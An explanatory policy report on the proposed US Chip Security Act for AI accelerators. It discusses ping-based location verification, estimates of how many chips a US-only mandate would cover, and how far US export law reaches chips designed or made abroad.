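# Whether US dominance in AI chip design makes allied agreement on chip security rules unnecessary

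## What a chip security mandate is and who makes an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Cloud companies and AI laboratories install these chips in data centres by the tens of thousands. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since 2022, but smugglers have been getting some in anyway. Congress is now close to adding a chip security mandate, a legal requirement that every exported accelerator come with a way to check where it is or who holds it. These checks are usually called chip security mechanisms, and they range from an inspector's visit to a coded reply that the chip sends over the internet.

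US companies design nearly all the accelerators sold outside China. Nvidia sells the most by a wide margin, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the rest. If the US government can therefore write the rule for almost every chip, it may not need its allies to agree to a mandate. Talks with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands might then take years and require concessions but add very little coverage.

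### Why control of design might be enough

The case for the US acting alone starts from the designer's control over what a chip does. The designer, meaning the company that specifies a chip and owns the design, determines everything down to the layout of the circuits. It also writes the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, and can revise it after the sale. The factory works from the designer's files and has no say in the functions they contain. If Nvidia's engineers add a function that responds to location checks, every copy of the chip will have it, whether it goes to Norway or Malaysia and whichever factory made it. A regulator who wants the function in millions of chips therefore needs to give an order to only a handful of companies, and three of the biggest have their headquarters in California.

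Nvidia has already done something like this without a law. On 30 November 2026 it announced a wider set of export-control programmes, as Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the programmes require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that can track processors for US government audits. The requirement applies wherever Nvidia has such customers, and no foreign parliament had to vote on it. It is less clear whether the software would catch a smuggler, who can buy through a front company and never install it.

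The argument works best for mechanisms inside the chip. It is weaker for inspections, because inspectors have to enter buildings in other countries, and for records of who holds the chips, because these depend on assemblers and resellers abroad reporting honestly what they did with them.

### From a design file to a data centre

An Nvidia accelerator bound for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, is designed by Nvidia's engineers in California and elsewhere, who send the layout as a file to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and it prints the circuits onto silicon wafers over several months. Its machines come largely from abroad, with the lithography tools that do the printing from ASML in the Netherlands and other equipment from Tokyo Electron in Japan and from American firms.

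The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor so that data can reach it fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM in South Korea. The third supplier, Micron, is American but has large memory factories in Taiwan and Japan. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies (the pieces cut from the wafer) and the HBM into one working unit. TSMC also does this step, mostly in Taiwan, with a process it calls CoWoS.

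A server maker then mounts the accelerators in servers, often eight to each, and adds power supplies, networking and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, is another big assembler. The finished server may pass through a distributor in Singapore before it reaches Malaysia. A chip can follow a route like this without ever entering the United States.

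At some point in the supply chain, someone must also install a device key, a secret number stored in the chip that lets it prove its identity. Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, that Infineon puts a cryptographic key into its devices at the factory to protect them along the rest of the supply chain. For most accelerators, a factory-installed key would be added in allied territory. Diversion, when a chip goes to a place or user that its export licence does not allow, tends to happen much later, among the distributors and data centres at the end of the supply chain.

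### The Chip Security Act

The most developed proposal for a mandate is the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447 in the House of Representatives and S. 1705 in the Senate. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025 with seven original cosponsors, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The proposal has the narrow purpose of letting US officials find out when a chip has been diverted, which they mostly can't do now. Tao Burga, who works on AI security at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that after a chip leaves port "there's really no way to locate it", and that in-person inspections rarely happen.

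Several smuggling cases have motivated the bill. The House select committee on China concluded in a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used advanced Nvidia chips, and ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026) presents the bill as a response to concerns in that report. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a smuggling case in which prosecutors allege that the defendants hid their activity by setting out dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. The editorial also mentions two Americans and a Chinese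 national whom the Justice Department accused of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. That is about $283,000 each, so the 600 were probably whole servers.

More suspicions followed in the autumn. The US government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. None of this gives a total for smuggling, since indictments cover only the smugglers who were caught.

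What would the Act require? The fullest recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which offered the Act as an addition to the House defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment the Commerce Department would have to require that exported accelerators have a chip security mechanism good enough to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern", a category that includes countries under a US arms embargo. The amendment lists these mechanisms:

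- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the approved buyer is supposed to keep the chips
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce judges reliable (a US company would also have to certify that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal)
- ping-based location checks, in which a trusted server at a known place exchanges signals with the chip
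- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could demand different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in designing, manufacturing, selling or distributing the chips to supply that information.

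These options are much looser than the bill Huizenga first introduced. According to a Legis1 summary that appears to follow the 2025 text, Commerce would have to require security mechanisms within 180 days, starting with location verification. Under the newer text, a cloud company's signed statement might be enough. Neither a statement nor an audit uses the designer's firmware, the one tool that makes a US-only mandate look so powerful in the argument from design. Commerce could therefore carry out the Act in full without using that firmware.

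Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require random ones, so an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the warehouse of dummy servers suggests that smugglers already plan for inspections. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), also gives little sign of a large inspectorate. The office estimates that Commerce's export-control bureau would need ten more full-time employees and $12 million through 2031 to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Companies would presumably do most of the checking.

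The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026. Its backers then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the 2027 NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. That month, Senate negotiators planned to include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to their own version, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks's office. Beijing called the chip measures a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) wrote in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

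In November Huang briefly lost the top job at Nvidia after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Lawmakers of both parties then pressed harder for chip controls, and Reuters quoted the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, on a "developing consensus" in Congress. As of 3 December, the negotiators still needed approval from only one lawmaker, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to fold the Act into the final defence bill, according to Faisal, who cites a Bloomberg report that the text could appear within days.

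As of 5 December 2026 the Act was not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass the final bill and President Trump had to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures pass at up to 65%. He gave that figure around the time of Scott's approval, and it may now be too low.

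The MATCH Act, a companion to the Chip Security Act in the same package, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment to China and give partner countries 150 days to align their own export controls. The companies it affects include ASML, which is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese. Congress wants allied governments to act where the sellers are foreign. The Chip Security Act, which covers chips designed mostly by American companies, has no comparable deadline for allies.

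### Finding a chip by timing its reply

The ping is the only listed mechanism that depends on the chip itself. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

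Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal had to go out and come back in that time, so the chip can be no further away than

distance ≤ (*t* ÷ 2) × 200 km.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables take detours and routers add delay. An operator can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer, because no signal can travel through fibre faster than light does.

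Locating a chip to within 1,000 km is too imprecise for some purposes, but it can be enough to rule out mainland China. All of mainland China lies more than 1,000 km from Tokyo, so a chip that replies to a server in Tokyo within 10 milliseconds isn't in mainland China. This is much harder to show from Taipei, because the Chinese coast is less than 200 km away and a server in Taipei would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds. The number of landmark servers the system needs, and their locations, therefore depend on geography.

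*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives timing-based location verification a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS. But GPS reception is unreliable inside a data centre, and someone can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment. IAPS estimates that a software-only timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

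The method can fail. To draw a smaller circle around a chip, an analyst may assume that internet traffic moves at its usual speed, say 100 km per millisecond, and conclude that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds is within 500 km. But an operator with dark fibre (a private cable free of congestion) could answer in 9 milliseconds from 900 km away. Using the 200 km figure avoids this error. Some designs have the chip time its own signals to public servers. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that the owner of a private data centre can impersonate those servers unless the chip can authenticate them. Anyone who extracted a device key could also have a different machine answer in the chip's place. A smuggler can simply leave the chip offline, which hides its location, though the lack of an answer gives investigators a lead. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce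 require companies to report such failures.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America relays his account from MIT Technology Review in *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The account rests on conversations with nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use tracking software, which suggests it thinks tracking can work. The system does seem untested across millions of chips and against determined smugglers, but it is hard to argue that the simpler task of telling whether a chip is in Japan or China is infeasible.

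### What allies could agree to, and for what purpose

Allied harmonization means that chip-producing allies adopt the same or compatible chip security requirements. Harmonization can vary in degree, and people who argue about whether it is necessary often have different degrees in mind.

The lightest option is for governments and companies to share records of which chips went where, by serial number, without any new rule about what a chip must be able to do. This would improve the Commerce Department's records, because when a Taiwanese firm assembles a server and a Singaporean firm resells it, those two firms hold the information about it.

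A common technical standard goes further. The allies would agree on the form of the signed reply in a location check, who runs the landmark servers, and how long a chip may go without replying before somebody investigates. A Korean or Japanese designer could then build the same function into its own chips, and one network of servers could check them all. Companies could adopt the standard before any government required it.

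Under matching law, each government would make the requirement binding on its own companies. This is the slowest grade to negotiate, but it is the only one that would bind a designer beyond the reach of US law, and the only one that would still bind allied companies if Washington later dropped its own mandate.

How much of this is worth seeking depends on the mechanism's purpose. The Act aims to detect diversion, so an export-control officer wants to know whether a particular chip has ended up somewhere it shouldn't be. Only the officer's own government has to believe the answer. Gaps do some harm, but catching half the smuggled chips is much better than catching none.

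Verifying a treaty is harder than enforcing export controls. If several countries, perhaps including China, agreed to limit how much computing power anyone devotes to training AI, each would have to satisfy the others that it was keeping to the limit. Chips inside the United States and chips designed by Chinese companies would count as much as exported ones. The other parties would also need some reason to trust readings from firmware written by an American company. IAPS makes a similar technical distinction between showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country and finding it wherever it is. It considers the first capability probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible but sees unresolved problems with the second. Gaps also matter more under a treaty, because if 50,000 accelerators fall outside the system, inspectors have to consider that they may all be in one undeclared data centre,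 whereas export-control officers can treat them as a leak.

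## Counting the chips a US mandate would cover

Even if US companies design nearly all AI chips, how much a US mandate would cover also depends on where the chips go, how many predate the rule, and how many keep reporting once they are abroad. Foreign-designed chips are one of the smallest gaps in coverage.

### How much each designer sells

Few chip companies publish how many accelerators they sell, so outsiders have to estimate the numbers. The fullest public attempt is *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. To add up different chips, the institute converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second (a coarse, fast kind of arithmetic common in AI) by the figure for an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many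 of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and software, which also affect real performance.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing revenue by price. Huang has disclosed that Nvidia sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. The full calculation splits each quarter's revenue among several chip models with different prices. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the results with Nvidia's own totals through October 2025. It estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, against Nvidia's 4 million, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, against Nvidia's 3 million, which is fairly close for an outside estimate. The method is less reliable for AMD, which reports its AI chips and its ordinary server processors as one business.

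Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's spending by the price per chip. It estimates from Broadcom's revenue that Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, and it works out the price from the cost of the processor die, memory and packaging. A TPU v7 costs around $5,000 to make, so if Broadcom keeps a gross margin of about 60%, Google pays around $12,000 for each. For Amazon, the main evidence is the company's statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place by early 2026.

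The figures for Huawei come from analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's newer 910C chips and 152,000 of the older 910B, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 in total, though it may count only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI's estimate is close to SemiAnalysis's, at 530,000 H100-equivalents for the year.

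Voronoi, a site for data graphics, published the following totals for the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | H100-equivalents, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia, Google and AMD make up 92% of this total, and Amazon brings the US share to 97%. The Huawei and Amazon figures are easy to check against the institute's annual estimates. Huawei's annual 530,000 averages 132,500 a quarter. Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100, that is about 217,000 H100-equivalents a quarter.

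The 97% is an estimate, but the US share would still be 94% even if the true Huawei figure were 1.5 times higher and every American figure 1.5 times lower. Most of the database's 90% intervals extend about that far in either direction. Past corrections have been large. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon's disclosure. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of Google's TPU capacity by 36%. But such errors mostly affect how the estimates divide capacity among US companies.

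The five-company total also leaves some designers out. Epoch AI thinks the chips it doesn't track probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The designers it names, Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and the start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, are all American. Broadcom has since begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which is also a US design. The Chinese designer Cambricon, now in the database but not in the table, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, equal to only about 29,000 H100-equivalents. If the entire missing 10% had foreign designers, which is very unlikely, the US share would fall to 87%.

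Newer figures don't change this much. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, and that total quarterly sales are growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, total sales in the third quarter would have been around 9 million H100-equivalents, so Google's share would still be a little over a fifth.

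None of the designers in these figures is from an allied country, so matching laws in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would barely change the share of chips whose designer is under some mandate.

### Most of the chips never leave the United States

The Chip Security Act would create a mandate on exports, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which are most of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The remaining 18% or so is in other countries.

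The estimate relies on customs records. This works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so a chip's first journey usually starts at a Taiwanese port. According to 何, the US share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Roughly 22% to 28% of capacity is therefore outside the United States, and the lower figure is the better guide to chips sold from now on.

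何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% by computing power, because it has more of the weaker models. An official planning inspections needs to know the number of chips, but computing power is the better measure for setting limits on AI training.

Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest US cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The similarity to the 72% located in the United States is mostly a coincidence, because the five companies run data centres in many other countries, while US cloud companies outside the five, such as CoreWeave, have large sites at home. Ownership matters for a mandate because Commerce could cover a Microsoft data centre in Europe with a signed statement from Microsoft. Chips abroad that belong to smaller foreign firms would be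 harder to cover.

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. A location check can't detect the renting, because the rented chips are where their owners say they are.

### How fast the old stock fades

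A new rule would normally apply to chips sold after it takes effect. Suppose total capacity multiplies by *g* each year, and nobody retires old chips. After *t* years, the chips that predate the rule make up

old share = 1 ÷ *g*ᵗ.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in AI computing capacity at 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, chips from before the rule would make up 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two. But that average includes the buying rush of 2023, and growth has since slowed. Capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year that Epoch AI measured, which would leave the old chips at 38% after one year and 15% after two. Retiring old chips would bring these shares down somewhat faster.

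If Commerce takes the full year it would have to impose the requirement, the stock of chips without a security mechanism could grow 2.6 times in the meantime.

Designers could shorten the wait by updating the firmware on some older chips. But a chip without a device key still couldn't prove its identity, and an owner with something to hide can refuse the update. Audits, by contrast, work on chips of any age.

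### Smuggled chips and gaming chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It reached this range using two methods. One starts from allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases. The other starts from the sellers of smuggled chips inside China and the volumes they handle. Smuggled chips have to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and Epoch AI found that they overlap substantially.

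Other evidence also points to large volumes. Juniewicz notes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the roughly $3 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips on this one route. Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* (December 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If that figure refers to whole data centres, it would be about 1.1 million H100s, because an H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips. That count is well above the median but inside the range.

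About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled is 3% of the world's AI computing power. But it is about an eighth of the capacity outside the United States. Export officers care about the second share, and by that measure smuggling looks like a much bigger problem.

A mandate can't do much about chips already in China. A chip smuggled after the rule takes effect should have a security mechanism. If that chip stops reporting, an official who wants to detect diversion can still count it as covered, provided the lost signal leads to an investigation, but an official checking compliance with a treaty would have to count it as missing.

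None of these totals include gaming processors or chips for self-driving cars. Some people use gaming processors for AI, so counting only data-centre accelerators slightly overstates how much of the world's useful capacity a mandate would cover.

### Putting the numbers together

Coverage is a product of shares:

coverage of all chips = *D* × *X* × *N* × *R*

*D* is the share of capacity with a US designer, and *X* is the share of that capacity which goes abroad. *N* is the share of the stock sold since the rule took effect, or 1 minus the old share. *R* is the share of those newer chips with a mechanism that reports reliably. To find the coverage of exported chips alone, leave out *D* and *X*:

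coverage of exported chips = *N* × *R*

*D* drops out because Huawei's chips are rarely exported and nobody needs to smuggle them into China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership assigns all of them to Chinese customers, for lack of evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

The cases below describe the position two years after a rule takes effect.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
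| *D*, US-designed | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| *X*, goes abroad | 15% (assumed) | 20% | 26% |
| *N*, sold since the rule | 75% (assumed) | 85% | 91% |
| *R*, reports reliably | 50% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) | 95% (assumed) |
| **Coverage of all chips** | **5%** | **13%** | **22%** |
| **Coverage of exported chips** | **38%** | **68%** | **86%** |

The low case for *D* assumes that every untracked chip is foreign. The middle and high values of *X* come from the location estimates for early 2026 and for the whole period since 2022, excluding China's own chips. The low value of *X* assumes that the US share keeps rising. The three cases for *N* assume that capacity grows by a factor of 2, 2.6 and 3.3 a year, and that the exported stock grows as fast as the rest. Past growth supports the two higher rates but doesn't guarantee them.

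*R* is a guess in every column, since it has to allow for false attestations, extracted device keys and customers who never install the software. It also affects the coverage of exported chips more than any other factor. In the middle case, raising *R* from 80% to 95% would increase that coverage from 68% to 81%, while updating the firmware on half of the old chips would increase it to only 74%.

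Allied governments could probably do more about *R* than about *D*. They have too few chip designers to add many to the mandate, but they can help with sales records and inspections.

*X* causes the largest loss in coverage of all chips. If Congress applied the same requirement to chips in the United States, which it could do without allied agreement, coverage in the middle case would rise from 13% to 66%.

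### Which chips to count

To measure how well a mandate catches diversion, coverage should be calculated as a share of exported chips. Chips in the US aren't export control failures, and counting them would make a useful mandate look almost worthless. An official could narrow the denominator further, to chips exported after the rule to countries where smugglers are active, and coverage would then equal *R*. A national average can still hide a serious problem. If 95% of exported chips report but most of those that don't belong to a few resellers in Malaysia, the mandate may be missing many of the chips it was meant to find.

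For a treaty that limits AI training, coverage has to be measured against every chip in the world. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. By that standard, even the high case of 22% is far too low. The paper proposes covering most existing chips by having countries declare them when they join. It also suggests that measurements taken outside the chip, such as power use and network traffic, might cover hardware without built-in security. Whether that would work for every chip is an open question.

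Declarations would still miss chips that nobody declares. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to a named company (the numbers appear to be H100-equivalents). Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. These chips will become a smaller share of the world's stock as it grows, but growth alone won't take them out of use. For a treaty with a fixed limit on computing power, an undeclared cluster of 50,000 H100s is equally dangerous whether it makes up 0.25% of the world's capacity or 0.01%.

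## Checking how far US law reaches chips made or designed abroad

Counting chips by designer understates how far a US mandate could reach. US export law covers foreign-made chips produced with American software and machines, as nearly all advanced chips are. On paper, the law therefore covers an accelerator that Nvidia ships from Taiwan to Malaysia, one that a South Korean firm designs for a customer in Seoul, and one that Huawei makes and sells in China. In practice, Washington can control the Nvidia chip fairly well up to the point of sale, the South Korean chip mostly through the foundry, and the Huawei chip hardly at all.

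### The foreign direct product rule

US export controls apply only to items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rulebook. Goods in the United States and goods made there qualify automatically. For goods made elsewhere, officials use the foreign direct product rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce office in charge of export controls, gathered into one section of the regulations. A later table, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), sets the different versions side by side. An official applying the version for advanced chips would check three things:

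- whether the chip is on the control list, which for AI accelerators mostly means category 3A090
- whether it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology
- whether it is going to a country that the rule covers.

Almost any advanced chip passes the second test, which requires no minimum share of American parts. Designers lay out circuits with software from Synopsys and Cadence, both based in California, and TSMC and Samsung use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers.

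The third test matters less than it used to because the advanced-chip version of the rule now applies worldwide, although the general national-security version still covers only goods bound for listed groups of countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license chip exports worldwide, introduced the broader scope in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan. A year later the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the plan was still legally in force, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that Commerce formally rescinded the plan on 19 November 2026 but kept the advanced-chip rule's worldwide scope. Because that scope is set by regulation, Commerce could narrow this widest part of US jurisdiction over chips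 without asking Congress.

A chip can be subject to the regulations and still need no licence, as with an accelerator going from Taiwan to a Norwegian company in Norway. This matters because the Chip Security Act's security requirement doesn't depend on whether the sale needs a licence.

### Which chips fall under 3A090

Commerce sorts controlled goods into numbered categories, and 3A090 is the one for advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the category its simpler present structure, which turns on two numbers:

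total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

performance density = total processing performance ÷ die area in mm²

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that 1,979 by 8 bits gives a total processing performance of about 15,800, and dividing by its die area of 814 mm² gives a density of about 19. A data-centre chip falls in the category if its performance is at least 4,800, or at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. The density tests stop designers from avoiding the rule by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one. A companion amendment from Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, would write the same thresholds into statute.

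Designers can still build chips that fall just below the thresholds. Nvidia built its H20 for the Chinese market with a performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just short of meeting any of the three tests. The H20's very fast memory still makes it useful for running AI models. Mast's amendment would cover it with a separate test for memory bandwidth.

The Chip Security Act covers items in 3A090 and related categories, including 4A090 for computers that contain such chips. It adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", so Commerce could include something like the H20. Apparently by accident, Huizenga's text doesn't exclude loose stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which have their own paragraph in 3A090. The November rule on data centres does exclude them, according to Morrison Foerster. Read literally, Huizenga's text could require SK Hynix to secure memory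 that it ships from South Korea to TSMC for packaging, although a memory stack can't respond to a ping. Commerce would presumably fix this in its regulations.

### An Nvidia chip on its way to Malaysia

Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A tag applied only at the US border would miss an accelerator shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. The Act avoids this problem by covering exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia counts as a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another.

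Since 19 November 2026, the same shipment has also needed a licence if the buyer is Malaysian-owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies this requirement to sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, provided someone files the required reports. Commerce can attach conditions to a licence, so it could demand location checks from a Malaysian-owned data centre without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

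The November rule also requires an operator anywhere in the world to get a licence before providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies even if the operator took no part in the original export, and linked data centres count together. Location checks miss this sort of renting, so the bureau would depend on operators knowing who their customers are and telling the truth about them. Some operators may not know that a customer is Chinese-owned, since a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore.

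Enforcement gets weaker with each sale. Nvidia has its headquarters, bank accounts and executives in the United States, and a violation of the Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In 2023 the bureau used a foreign direct product rule to fine the disk-drive maker Seagate, which was also exposed to US enforcement, $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. A Malaysian reseller with no US assets has less to fear. The bureau can put the reseller on its Entity List, a blacklist that cuts a company off from controlled goods, but the owners can open another company under a new name.

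### A chip designed in South Korea or Japan

Suppose a South Korean start-up designs an accelerator with a total processing performance of 8,000 and has TSMC or Samsung manufacture it. The chip's performance is well above the 3A090 threshold, and it is made with American software and equipment, so the foreign direct product rule applies. The start-up would need a US licence to sell it to China or Malaysia but not to a Japanese cloud company.

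The Act goes further. It takes its definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer from the 2018 law, which applies them to items already under US control. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Read literally, the Act would make Commerce require a security mechanism for a chip designed in Seoul, made by Samsung nearby and sold to a data centre in Seoul. Commerce could accept an occasional signed statement in a case like this, but it would still hold a power that no South Korean legislator had voted for.

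The start-up might ignore a letter from the US government, but its suppliers would find that much harder because TSMC and Samsung can't run their most advanced factories without American machines and spare parts. The start-up also needs American design software for its next chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security already uses the foundries this way. In January 2025, after TSMC had made dies that ended up in Huawei processors, the bureau issued its foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries had to comply from 31 January. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that any advanced logic chip it handles is a 3A090 chip for data centres, and treat it as one unless it can show otherwise.

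The rule as issued offered several ways to do that. The chip's designer could be on a list of approved companies, or could count as "authorized", a status that firms from Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and other close partners received automatically at first and later had to apply for. For other designers, the foundry or an approved packager could attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading accelerator. (An H100 has 80 billion.)

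The foundry rule is still in force, and the November 2026 rule tightened it. Designers that are neither approved nor authorized now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, the change is aimed at Chinese companies that order chips through shell companies in third countries. The newspaper also reports worries that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. They had used the approved-packager route to handle such orders quickly.

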